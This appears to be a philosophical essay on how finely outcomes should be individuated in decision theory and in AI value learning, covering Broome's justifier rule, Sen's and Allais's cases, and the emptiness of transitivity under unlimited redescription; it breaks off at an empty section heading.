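# How finely a value learner may distinguish outcomes when it infers preferences

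## Outcomes, preferences and inferring preferences from choices

Decision theory studies how a person's choices should fit what they believe and want. Philosophers and economists developed it to judge and explain human choices. AI researchers now also use it to build value learners, AI systems that infer what people want from their choices or feedback and then act on what they infer. All of this work first needs a rule for when two outcomes, the things that choices lead to, count as the same. This rule is called the individuation of outcomes.

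Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, recounts a case from the economist Amartya Sen that shows why the rule matters. A guest at a friend's house picks one of two desserts, and the friend eats the other. Between an orange and a big apple, the guest takes the big apple. Between an orange and a small apple, the guest takes the orange. Between the two apples, the guest politely takes the small one. If we describe the outcomes by fruit alone, these choices form a cycle, so no ranking of the three fruits can produce them. But if we split "small apple" into "small apple, leaving the big one" and "small apple, leaving an orange", a ranking fits all three choices: the small apple that leaves the big one, then the big apple, then the orange, then the small apple that leaves an orange. Replacing one outcome with two or more finer ones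 in this way is called redescription.

Suppose a household assistant orders the guest's fruit and has only these three choices to learn from. If its descriptions draw few distinctions, it recognises just three outcomes and must treat at least one choice as a mistake, but it can't tell from the record which one. If it discards the choice between the two apples, it will infer that the guest's favourite is the big apple. If it discards the choice between the orange and the small apple, it will infer the small apple, and if it discards the choice between the orange and the big apple, it will infer the orange. With finer descriptions, the assistant finds no mistake, and it can order big apples for evenings when the guest eats alone. So it needs a rule about how finely to distinguish outcomes before it can infer what to buy. A loose rule is risky because, with enough distinctions, any pattern of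 choices counts as consistent, including choices that somebody tricked the guest into making.

### The parts of a decision

In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma uses the example of deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. She assumes the boat is as likely to be seaworthy as not. The table lists her outcomes, with a number for how good each one is.

| | Boat seaworthy | Boat not seaworthy | Expected utility |
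|---|---|---|---|
| Live on a boat | Life on a boat, no storm damage (200) | Life on a boat, storm damage (20) | 110 |
| Stay in home town | Life as usual (100) | Life as usual (100) | 100 |

An option is something the person can choose, such as living on the boat. A state is a condition outside the person's control that affects the result, such as the boat being seaworthy. An outcome is the result of a choice as described in the model of the decision, such as "life on a boat, storm damage". The menu is the set of options available in one choice, here the boat and the home town. It would change if a friend offered a spare room in Lisbon. A frame is a way of presenting the options that doesn't change them. For example, a boat dealer might say that half of such boats stay dry, or that half of them leak. The context of a choice consists of its menu and frame.

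A preference is a ranking of one thing above another, for instance of an undamaged year at sea above life as usual. Some economists identify preferences with choices, but most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice. A utility function gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher ones, as with 200, 100 and 20 in the table. The expected utility of an option is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each state:

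EU(A) = Σ p(S) · u(outcome of A in S)

For the boat this comes to 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, against 100 for staying at home, so Thoma's sailor should go.

Few people find such numbers by looking inward, so the numbers are usually inferred from choices between gambles. In the encyclopedia's example, someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This person chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and the chance of Cardiff is raised until the person is indifferent. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. It scores 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Both scales are equally correct, because the numbers measure only how large one gap between outcomes is compared with another, and the zero point and the unit can be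 chosen freely.

Describing the outcomes takes more care than choosing the numbers. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory made tables like the one above standard, required an outcome to be equally desirable whichever state it occurs in. "I drink lemonade this weekend" fails that requirement, because lemonade is better on a hot day. The modeller therefore has to list "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather" as separate outcomes, and split these again if it matters whether the friend sharing the jug likes lemonade. Thoma admits that her own table also fails the requirement, since she would value an undamaged year on the boat differently with and without enough money to live on. Before doing any mathematics, the modeller has to decide how finely to divide the outcomes by judging what matters to the chooser.

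### Transitivity, the sure-thing principle and what follows from them

Write A ≻ B for "the person prefers A to B" and A ⪰ B for "the person likes A at least as much as B". Transitivity is the requirement that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C:

if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C.

Someone who prefers tiramisu to panna cotta and panna cotta to cannoli must prefer tiramisu to cannoli. The best-known argument for this requirement is the money pump. Suppose a person prefers an orange to a small apple, a big apple to an orange, and a small apple to a big apple. If this person starts with a small apple, they will pay a cent to swap it for an orange, another cent to swap the orange for a big apple, and a third to swap the big apple for a small one. They then have a small apple again and three cents less, though each trade looked like an improvement.

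The sure-thing principle concerns choices under uncertainty. If two options lead to the same outcome in some states, then the preference between them should depend only on the states in which they differ. In symbols, let E be an event, such as rain, and let X, Y, Z and W be outcomes:

if (X if E, Z if not) ⪰ (Y if E, Z if not), then (X if E, W if not) ⪰ (Y if E, W if not).

Both options share outcome Z, so replacing it with W in both should not change which option a person prefers. Many people violate this in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. In the encyclopedia's version, an organiser draws one of a hundred numbered tickets.

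| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1 because lottery 2 is a sure thing, yet they prefer lottery 3 to lottery 4. The two choices differ only in the last column, so these people violate the principle if outcomes are described purely as sums of money.

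Both formulas repeat letters, so they depend on how outcomes are individuated. Transitivity links the comparison of A with B to the comparison of B with C only if B is the same outcome in both. Likewise, the sure-thing principle applies only if the $0 in lottery 1 is the same outcome as the $0 in lottery 3.

Axioms like these matter because mathematicians have used them to prove representation theorems. A representation theorem proves that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, then they maximise some utility function. In the simplest case, where the menu is finite and involves no uncertainty, transitivity and completeness are enough. Completeness requires that the person can compare any two options. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a stronger theorem for lotteries with known probabilities. Savage's theorem, which uses the sure-thing principle, derives the person's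 probabilities as well as the utilities. The theorems don't establish whether anything in the person's head corresponds to these utilities and probabilities. As Thoma points out, they establish that one can represent the person as maximising expected utility, which doesn't rule out representing the same person in some other way.

### Judging choices and interpreting them

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, distinguishes a normative use of such a theorem from an interpretive one. A normative theorist asks whether people choose as they should, and uses the axioms as the test. An interpretive theorist wants to find out what people believe and desire, so assumes that they roughly satisfy the axioms and infers their beliefs and desires from their choices.

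In Buchak's example, someone usually carries an umbrella when the forecast gives at least a 50% chance of rain, but leaves it at home one day when rain is almost certain. The normative theorist counts that day as a failure. The interpreter concludes that this person finds carrying an umbrella a moderate nuisance compared with getting wet, and dismisses the exception as carelessness. Buchak's general method is to find the consistent set of preferences closest to the person's actual ones and infer their desires from that set. As Thoma explains, this works only if people's choices mostly reflect their preferences, their preferences mostly satisfy the axioms, and the utilities derived from the theorem match what they really desire.

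A value learner interprets choices, but it usually takes its axioms from the normative theory. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, researchers assume that behaviour approximately maximises some utility or reward function, and the representation theorems lend support to this assumption. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the assumption is poor because people depart from it systematically. For example, people respond to framing and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. When someone violates an axiom, a person judging the choices can call them inconsistent, but a value learner that assumes consistency must attribute the violation to chance or a bias, or else conclude that the outcomes needed a finer description.

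The normative theory also has a philosophical basis. David Hume held that reason does not forbid preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. John Broome, the philosopher whose work started much of the debate about individuation, separates two versions of this view in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). Extreme Humeans hold only that no single preference is irrational. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are. For them, preferences about means must fit preferences about ends, and preferences must be consistent with one another as the axioms of decision theory require.

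Moderate Humeanism is attractive because it leaves people's ends up to them but still allows their preferences to be criticized. All of that criticism must come from the axioms. A moderate Humean can object that a preference clashes with another, but not that it is silly or cruel. Even the constraint on means and ends is a relation between preferences, and Buchak suggests reading the axioms as an attempt to state that constraint exactly. If the axioms ruled nothing out, moderate Humeanism would be no different from extreme Humeanism.

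### How a value learner works

A value learner starts with observed choices, such as the routes drivers take or the chatbot answers people pick from a pair. One standard way to infer preferences from these choices is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers supply a reward function, a set of numerical scores, and the system learns by trial and error which behaviour scores highest. The inverse method starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust also stress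 that many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and that more data alone does not remove this difficulty.

People also make mistakes, so the learner needs a bias model, an account of how their choices depart from their preferences. The most common one allows only for random errors. It makes the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(β · EU(c)), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. In the boat example, a β of 0.1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the boat, and a β of zero gives a 50% chance. Systematic errors are harder to handle, and choices alone may not reveal them. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this for one simple kind of bias in *From Observation to Intervention*. In their model, a gambler who mistakes 40% of losses for wins treats a machine that pays out half the time exactly as a gambler who makes no such mistakes treats one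 that pays out 70% of the time. Once the learner has estimated the reward function, it chooses whatever scores highest on it. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah describes the most ambitious version of this plan, in which the system pursues what people care about more capably than they could themselves. Such a system has to distinguish people's mistakes from their aims, or it will pursue both.

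## How redescribing outcomes makes any choice pattern consistent

Redescribing the outcomes made the dessert guest's choices consistent, and a finer description is often a better account of what a person was choosing between. But redescription can make any set of choices consistent, sensible or not, so if a theory allows it without limit, no choices count as inconsistent.

### Maurice and Herb

Broome's best-known example, which appears in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, concerns a man called Maurice who is choosing how to spend his holidays. Between home and Rome, Maurice stays at home, because cities bore him. Between Rome and mountaineering, he goes to Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. Between mountaineering and home, though, he goes mountaineering, because he would think himself a coward if he stayed at home. Turning down the mountains for Rome doesn't trouble him, since he regards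 that as cultured. His preferences run in a circle:

home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home.

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, sets out the usual repair, which splits "home" in two:

home, not a coward ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, a coward.

Each outcome now occurs only once, and the ranking is transitive. Mamou splits the outcome in the same way but uses the labels "home when offered Rome" and "home when offered mountaineering". These labels describe only what else was on offer, whereas Filipović's describe what Maurice minds.

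Filipović points out that anyone can end up with preferences like Maurice's if they care about two or more features of the outcomes, and those features clash in some pairings but not in others.

Filipović contrasts Maurice with an investor called Herb, who chooses between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen and whose only objective is a higher return. Herb hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, and of buying Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault. Yet he thinks it's a good idea to buy Fiat when the alternative is Renault. So he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. Splitting "Fiat" repairs this too:

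Fiat against Renault ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat against Volkswagen.

The two repairs have the same form, so the axioms can't distinguish Maurice from Herb. But Maurice has a reason to split his outcome. For him, staying at home after refusing the mountains is a worse way to spend a week than staying at home after refusing Rome, and he can explain why. Herb cares only about the return, and a Fiat share pays the same return whichever other share the broker mentioned.

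A moderate Humean can call Herb's preferences irrational because they fit badly with his own end. But suppose Herb also wants, for its own sake, never to hold Fiat after turning down Volkswagen, and has similar wishes about the other pairs. His preferences then serve his ends perfectly. Anyone who still calls them irrational is objecting to the ends themselves, which moderate Humeans no longer do.

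Filipović also gives a general method for removing cycles. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, an interpreter can replace A with two outcomes, "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", and the preferences are no longer cyclic. This works whatever A, B and C are. If any such redescription is acceptable, transitivity rules out no pattern of preferences, which Mamou calls the emptiness problem. Broome saw the same danger, asking "Where will it all end?", and proposed distinguishing outcomes only where a preference between them would be justified.

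### Sen's cake and tea

Redescription can also make choices consistent when an extra option changes a person's choice among the old ones. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses two such cases from Amartya Sen. In one, two people share a cake, and the one who chooses first politely avoids the largest piece. She takes the small piece when the only other piece is medium, but takes the medium piece when there is also a large one. In the other case, a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation home for tea, but decides not to go when the acquaintance then offers her a choice of tea or cocaine.

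Both people violate the contraction property, which economists also call Chernoff's condition or property α. Write C(S) for whatever a person chooses from menu S. The property requires that an option chosen from a menu should still be chosen when other options drop out:

if x ∈ C(A), B ⊂ A and x ∈ B, then x ∈ C(B).

Someone who takes the medium piece out of three should still take it when the large piece is removed. Someone who stays away when offered tea or cocaine should also stay away when offered only tea. Baccelli and Mongin regard this property as more basic than transitivity, because people who violate it can't be choosing by any fixed ranking of pairs, transitive or not.

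The standard repair for the second case splits tea into "tea when tea is the only offer" and "tea when tea and cocaine are offered". The shorter menu is then no longer part of the longer one, so the contraction property holds vacuously, meaning that it has nothing to apply to.

Baccelli and Mongin repair the cake example in two ways. The first describes each option by who gets what, such as "small for her, medium for the other". When there is a third piece, that option becomes "small for her, medium or large for the other", so again the two menus share no options. The second describes the pieces by rank. The person who chooses first faces "next-to-largest" and "largest" when there are two pieces, and "smallest", "next-to-largest" and "largest" when there are three.

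Baccelli and Mongin write that the property holds only vacuously after either repair, which seems too harsh on the description by rank. Under that description, the shorter menu is contained in the longer one and she takes the second-largest piece from both, so her choices satisfy the property non-vacuously. The description by rank also merges outcomes as well as splitting them, since it treats the small piece out of two and the medium piece out of three as the same outcome. It also lets us predict that she will take the second-largest piece from every other plate of cake.

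Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, explain another difference between the cake and the tea. The cake eater uses a criterion that depends on the menu, because nobody can identify the largest piece without looking at the others. The woman invited to tea learns about her host from the menu. They compare her to a restaurant customer described by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in 1957, who orders fish when the menu offers steak and fish, then switches to steak on hearing that the kitchen also has frog's legs and fried snails. In the customer's experience, only good restaurants serve those, and only a good restaurant can be trusted to cook steak well.

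The customer wants good steak, which an interpreter can describe without mentioning snails. The interpreter can likewise describe the woman's second option as "tea with someone who has cocaine at home". Unlike a label that records only the host's offer, that description predicts that she would also stay away if a neighbour told her about the cocaine.

### A score that fits every choice

An interpreter needs no story about manners or cowardice to make choices consistent. Attach to each option x the menu S it came from, so that the outcome is the pair (x, S), "x chosen from S". Then define

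u(x, S) = 1 if the person chooses x from S, and 0 otherwise.

On every menu, the person takes an option that scores 1 and leaves the options that score 0, so they maximise u whatever they chose. The ranking is transitive because it orders outcomes by their numerical scores. Maurice's three choices involve six tagged outcomes. Home when the alternative is Rome, Rome when the alternative is mountaineering, and mountaineering when the alternative is home each score 1, and the three options he turned down score 0.

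The construction works because each tagged outcome belongs to exactly one menu, so comparisons from different menus never share an outcome and transitivity cannot link them. An interpreter could also fit every choice without tags by giving all options the same score, but that would mean the person never cared which one they got. The tagged score ranks each chosen option strictly above the ones the person rejected.

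Redescribing outcomes removes the limit that transitivity places on patterns of choice. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so if a person strictly prefers one member of each pair, there are 2^(n(n − 1)/2) possible patterns. Only n! of these, the number of ways to order n options, come from a transitive ranking.

| Options | Possible patterns | Transitive patterns | Ruled out without tags | Ruled out with tags |
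|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 120 | 904 | 0 |

With three options, transitivity rules out only two of the eight possible patterns of pairwise choice: the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and its reverse. With ten options, only about one pattern in ten million is transitive, so choices that fit would be strong evidence that the person has a ranking. If each outcome is tagged with the menu it was chosen from, every pattern fits, so fitting is no evidence of a ranking.

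The result is the same for larger menus. With three options, a person can face three pairs and one menu of all three, which allows 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways of choosing. Only six of these, one for each ranking of the options, satisfy the contraction property without tags, but all 24 satisfy it with tags.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe in general form the range of possibilities between tagging nothing and tagging everything. For each option x, they introduce a relation ~ₓ between pairs such as (x, A) and (x, B), which means that choosing x from menu A is indistinguishable from choosing x from menu B in the respects that the person's criteria refer to. If the relation always holds, the menu never matters and the result is the original theory. If it never holds between different menus, the result is the tagged score.

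Useful descriptions lie in between. Another of Sen's polite guests takes a pear when the fruit tray holds several pears and one apple, but takes an apple when it holds two apples. An interpreter could distinguish taking the last apple from taking an apple when others remain, and ignore every other difference between trays. If the guest takes an apple from a tray of two apples and three pears, but leaves both apples when there are only two pears, this interpreter will find the choices inconsistent, but one who treats the same fruit from different trays as different outcomes will not.

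### Utilities over whole histories

AI researchers have the same result for agents that act over time. Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, considers agents that observe something, act, observe again and act again. The full sequence of observations and actions is the agent's interaction history. Dewey asks whether agents that maximise expected utility over such histories share any characteristic behaviour, and proves that they don't, because every agent is one of them. Take any agent A whose past determines its next action, and define

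U(history) = 1 if every action in it is the one A would take at that point, and 0 otherwise.

Agent A is certain to score 1, the highest possible score, so A maximises U. A history contains everything the agent observed before acting, including any menu, so it works like a very long tag.

The scoring has to be all or nothing. Suppose instead that an agent earned one point for each step at which it acted as A would. The agent might then score higher by departing from A once, if doing so kept it running longer and let it collect more points afterwards.

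Rohin Shah used this result against one argument for expecting dangerous AI. According to that argument, a very capable system won't make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards, so it will behave like an expected utility maximiser and therefore pursue some goal in the world, perhaps at people's expense. Shah replied that behaving like an expected utility maximiser implies nothing about goals. A robot that only twitches maximises the utility function over histories that gives 1 to exactly those twitches, yet it isn't trying to achieve anything. Shah still thought people would probably build systems with goals, but the reasons to expect this are what people want from AI and how they train it, not coherence alone.

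AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares such agents to air travellers in its discussion of Shah's argument. Someone who flies out and back ends up where they started with less money, like the victim of a money pump, but doesn't mind because they wanted the trip. An agent might likewise care about whole histories, in which case "any behavior might conceivably be what a creature wants".

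A utility function over world states is more informative than one over whole histories. A world state is how things are at one time. If only the final state matters, two histories that end in the same state must get the same score. Suppose a warehouse robot chooses where to leave a crate. It picks bay 2 over bay 1, bay 3 over bay 2, and bay 1 over bay 3. No scores for the three bays can make all of these choices best, so the robot isn't maximising a utility over the crate's final position. If it had consistently favoured bay 3, one could predict that it would look for another route when somebody blocked the corridor, and being predictable in this way is much of what people mean by having a goal.

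Restricting a utility function to states helps only if a rule limits how much detail a state may contain. If a state includes the robot's log of past offers and movements, no two histories end in the same state, and a utility function over states can again fit any behaviour.

### The Allais choices

Redescribing outcomes can also make Allais's pair of choices consistent with the sure-thing principle. Baccelli and Mongin present the choices with the original amounts, in millions of French francs. A person draws one ball from an urn of a hundred.

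| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| q₁ | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| p₂ | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| q₂ | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to choose p₁ over q₁ and q₂ over p₂. The attraction of p₁ is again its certainty. In the second choice the person will probably get nothing either way, so they may as well try for the larger prize. No utility function over sums of money fits both choices. Preferring p₁ to q₁ requires

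0.89·u(100) + 0.11·u(100) > 0.89·u(100) + 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0),

and preferring p₂ to q₂ requires

0.89·u(0) + 0.11·u(100) > 0.89·u(0) + 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0).

Subtracting 0.89·u(100) from both sides of the first inequality and 0.89·u(0) from both sides of the second reduces both to 0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0). So anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers p₁ to q₁ must also prefer p₂ to q₂, whatever utilities they assign to the prizes.

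The usual redescription concerns ball 11. A person who chose q₁ and draws it has thrown away a certain hundred million, and will regret it. A person who chose q₂ and draws it would probably have won nothing in any case, so the regret is weaker. If the outcomes are "0 with regret" and "0 without regret", the two inequalities no longer contain the same terms, and Allais's choices require only that

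0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0 with regret) and

0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0 without regret) > 0.11·u(100).

Suppose winning nothing without regret scores 0, winning a hundred million francs scores 1, and winning five hundred million scores 1.2. Both inequalities then hold if winning nothing with regret scores below −1. On these numbers, the person must dislike the regret more than they like winning a hundred million francs, and two choices are little evidence for that. But if five hundred million scores only 1.11, any score below −0.1 for winning nothing with regret is enough. We can't tell from the choices which of these descriptions is true of the person.

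Baccelli and Mongin object that the redescription leaves out some regrets. Someone who chose p₁ and draws one of balls 1 to 10 has missed out on five hundred million, and may regret that too. If the table includes all such regrets, the result depends on how they balance, which economists have tried to settle with full theories of regret. Baccelli and Mongin also object that the sure-thing principle holds only vacuously. The redescription allows Allais's pair of choices without implying it, and equally allows the opposite pair, q₁ and p₂, if the person enjoys regret.

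Decision theorists noticed the problem early. In 1968 Raiffa, discussing this response to Allais, complained that with such flexibility "no longer is zero the same as zero". The psychologist Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that, without constraints on how to interpret outcomes, one can always satisfy the axioms, but the theory then "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". In 1979 Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson called for a balance between redefining outcomes and letting a violation of the axioms stand. In the passages Baccelli and Mongin quote, none of these writers gives a rule for striking that balance.

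### What unlimited redescription costs

If redescribing outcomes can make any pattern of choices consistent, nobody can use the axioms to criticise choices. This is most serious for moderate Humeans, because they think rationality requires only consistency. Broome concluded that a moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Bhattacharyya and colleagues agree, even though their framework makes his examples formally consistent. An interpreter must already know something about the person's motives to decide which menus to treat alike.

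Distinguishing outcomes too finely also makes choices harder to predict, which matters even to someone who doesn't want to criticise anybody. Suppose a travel agent offers Maurice home, Rome and mountaineering all at once. One interpreter distinguishes cowardly from non-cowardly ways of staying at home. Staying at home would be cowardly here because it would mean refusing the mountains, and Maurice ranks that outcome last. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, so this interpreter would expect him to choose Rome. An interpreter who tagged every option with its menu couldn't predict his choice, because they would have no scores for a menu of three until Maurice had chosen from it.

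The loss grows with the number of options. A ranking of 20 products determines the choice from each of the 1,048,555 possible menus of two or more products. With tags, a value learner would have to observe a choice from every menu, and if the tags also included the date, it couldn't use even those observations to predict tomorrow's choices.

The tagged score also doesn't determine how outcomes on different menus compare. When only "home" is split, Rome is the same outcome in both of the choices where it appears, and so is mountaineering. Maurice's choices then imply that he prefers staying at home without cowardice to going mountaineering, though nobody has offered him that choice. With full tags, his choices show only which item he preferred on each menu. The function would still fit everything he did if ten were added to every score on one menu, or if every score on another were multiplied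 by a hundred.

A value learner that can influence which options people get needs these comparisons. The simple version of the score, which uses only ones and zeros, makes them badly because it rates every menu as equally good. A woman who hands her wallet to a mugger to avoid being stabbed takes the best option on that menu and scores 1, the same as when she picks the better of two desserts. A learner that maximised this score would have no reason to keep her away from the mugger.

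## Broome's proposal: outcomes differ only where a preference between them is justified

Anyone who allows some redescriptions but not others needs a way to tell which differences between outcomes count. Broome proposes that a difference counts only if it could justify preferring one outcome to the other. Being a coward might make a week at home worse, so Maurice may be entitled to split "home" in two. Herb isn't entitled to split "Fiat", because nothing similar makes a Fiat share better or worse.

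### Merging outcomes or requiring indifference

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposes a principle of individuation, which Filipović quotes: two outcomes are distinct if and only if some difference between them "makes it rational to have a preference between them". Broome calls such a difference a justifier. Without one, an interpreter must treat the two as a single outcome.

The other form treats the outcomes as distinct and restricts preferences instead. Under this rational requirement of indifference, a person must be indifferent between two outcomes if and only if no justifier separates them.

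Herb's case shows why both forms have the same effect. Suppose turning down Volkswagen rather than Renault is not a justifier. Under the principle of individuation, "Fiat" is then a single outcome, so Herb's preferences are still circular.

Under the requirement of indifference there are still two Fiat outcomes, and his preferences form a line:

Fiat against Renault ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat against Volkswagen.

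Transitivity now implies that Herb prefers Fiat against Renault to Fiat against Volkswagen. But he has to be indifferent between them, so he is irrational whether or not he has this preference. The same problem arises with utilities. If both Fiat outcomes must score x, Renault must score less than x, and Volkswagen must score less than Renault but more than x, which is impossible. The tagged score fits any choices, but it doesn't score the two Fiat outcomes equally, since it gives 1 to Fiat against Renault and 0 to Fiat against Volkswagen.

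The two forms differ in how openly they restrict Herb. Merging the Fiat outcomes looks like a decision about wording, since it leaves only one outcome and so no preference to forbid. The requirement of indifference forbids the preference outright. Broome regards the two as essentially one condition, and calls a justifier "simply the opposite of a rational requirement of indifference". A Humean who is happy to accept a rule about wording should therefore check whether it also restricts which preferences are rational.

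### The argument against moderate Humeanism

Broome uses the rule against moderate Humeans, who think that only combinations of preferences can be irrational. Mamou reconstructs the argument in seven steps:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences among home, Rome and mountaineering are rational but not transitive.
3. Splitting "home" makes his preferences transitive, so he doesn't violate the requirement after all.
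4. If people may split outcomes however they like, transitivity rules nothing out, which is unacceptable.
5. There are two ways to prevent this: forbid some splits, or require indifference between some outcomes.
6. Moderate Humeans must reject both.
7. So moderate Humeanism collapses into extreme Humeanism, on which any set of preferences is rational.

The first two steps contradict each other, and splitting "home" removes the contradiction. The rest of the argument works out the drawbacks of that solution, and it depends most on step 6. Broome supports that step, in a passage Mamou quotes, by saying that a requirement of indifference "denies that certain specific preferences are rational". Such a requirement forbids Herb to prefer one Fiat outcome to the other, however well that preference fits with everything else he wants. But *Can a Humean be moderate?* defines a Humean as someone who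 believes that no preference can be irrational.

Broome's conclusion is a little narrower than step 7 suggests. He argues that a moderate Humean must allow any pattern of practical preferences, meaning preferences between options that a person could choose between. Consistency might still restrict preferences that nobody could act on. The philosopher James Dreier bases his defence of moderate Humeanism on this possibility. He denies step 4, because he thinks transitivity can still rule out some preferences when people split outcomes freely.

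Mamou denies step 6. He argues that decision theory starts only after the outcomes have been described. Moderate Humeanism, as he understands it, is about preferences among outcomes already described, so its supporters neither accept nor reject limits on the descriptions. He thinks Broome's argument may therefore be a category mistake. Filipović (2023), in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, calls Mamou's reply an elegant Humean solution. But Mamou concedes that a general argument against Humeanism might still succeed at the earlier stage, when the descriptions are chosen. This is a large concession, because a theory of description that forbids a split Herb cares about overrules one of his preferences, whether or not we call that theory part of decision theory.

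Filipović's own later solution is to give up step 1. He would keep "home" as one outcome and accept that Maurice is rational with circular preferences. Baccelli and Mongin do not discuss Maurice, but their general conclusion counts against step 3. They think redescribing outcomes is not an easy way to avoid a counterexample, and that one must eventually defend either the axiom or the preferences that violate it.

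None of these replies shows that a Humean can rule out Herb's split while accepting his preferences as they are, so Broome's argument still seems right to me on that point.

### Cowardice, silliness and the return on a share

To apply the rule to Maurice, we need to know whether staying at home instead of going to the mountains would really be cowardly. As Filipović reads Broome, if it would be, Maurice has a justifier, because a cowardly week at home is worse than an ordinary one. Mamou reads the principle as implying that Maurice's two "home" outcomes are identical. The readings probably differ because Mamou labels the outcomes by what else was on offer, which is not a justifier by itself, whereas cowardice might be.

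Maurice's own opinion doesn't settle whether his preference is justified. If the mountain rescue service has issued an avalanche warning, refusing to go is sensible, and Maurice is wrong if he still thinks himself a coward. Unless his shame itself justifies a preference between the two outcomes, an interpreter has to treat them as one, and his preferences become cyclic even though he feels the same as before.

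Broome can appeal to facts of this kind because his theory starts from what is good, not from what people prefer. *The Coherence of Good* (1991), a chapter of *Weighing Goods*, argues that the relation "better than" satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. A difference between outcomes can be a justifier if it makes one better than the other. Herb's two Fiat outcomes bring the same return, so if the return is all that matters, they are equally good and he has no justifier.

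Filipović tests the rule with a variant of Maurice's case in which Maurice has the same three preferences but cowardice isn't involved. If he stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly watching it if he had turned down mountaineering. He wouldn't feel silly if he had turned down Rome, because he wouldn't watch anything about Rome. Splitting "home" into "home, feeling silly" and "home, not feeling silly" makes his preferences transitive again.

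It's unclear whether silliness is a justifier. In another example, Broome rejects a split because comparing an outcome with different alternatives may bring different considerations to mind without changing how good the outcome is. Filipović guesses from this, with little confidence, that Broome would also reject the split based on silliness. He also thinks the reasoning is circular, because we can't decide whether Maurice may distinguish the outcomes without knowing whether one is better, which depends on whether Maurice can rationally distinguish them.

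Broome can escape the circle if he has an account of goodness that doesn't depend on which preferences are rational. But the result depends on which account he uses. Some philosophers think only feelings make a life go better or worse, some think what matters is getting what one wants, and others think certain things are good for people whatever they feel or want. The table applies a simple version of each account to Maurice and Herb, including the version of Herb who has a special wish about Fiat.

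| Is this difference a justifier? | Only feelings matter | Only getting what one wants matters | Only goods such as courage and money matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maurice would be a coward | Only if he would feel bad about it | Yes | Yes |
| Maurice would feel silly | Yes | Yes, if he wants to avoid the feeling | No |
| Herb hates buying Fiat over Volkswagen, but wants only a high return | Yes, if the hatred makes him unhappy | No | No |
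| Herb wants, for its own sake, never to hold Fiat after refusing Volkswagen | Only if he would feel bad about it | Yes | No |

Only the account in the last column always accepts Maurice's cowardice as a justification and always rejects Herb's reasons. It also rejects the discomfort of a man who would feel foolish throughout his holiday. If getting what one wants is all that matters, people can justify any distinction between outcomes by having a suitable desire, so the rule excludes very little.

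Filipović argues that silliness and Herb's hatred are both unpleasant feelings that depend on the rejected alternative, so anyone who accepts silliness as a justifier but not hatred needs a list of "rationally allowed feelings". One could avoid the list by weighing every feeling by how unpleasant it is and how long it lasts. Herb would then be rational if his hatred spoiled his week, and irrational if it vanished as soon as he had bought the shares. This version of the rule still excludes many splits, since most changes to a menu don't affect how anyone feels afterwards, but it no longer implies that Herb's preferences are irrational whatever he feels.

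### What "rational" means in the rule

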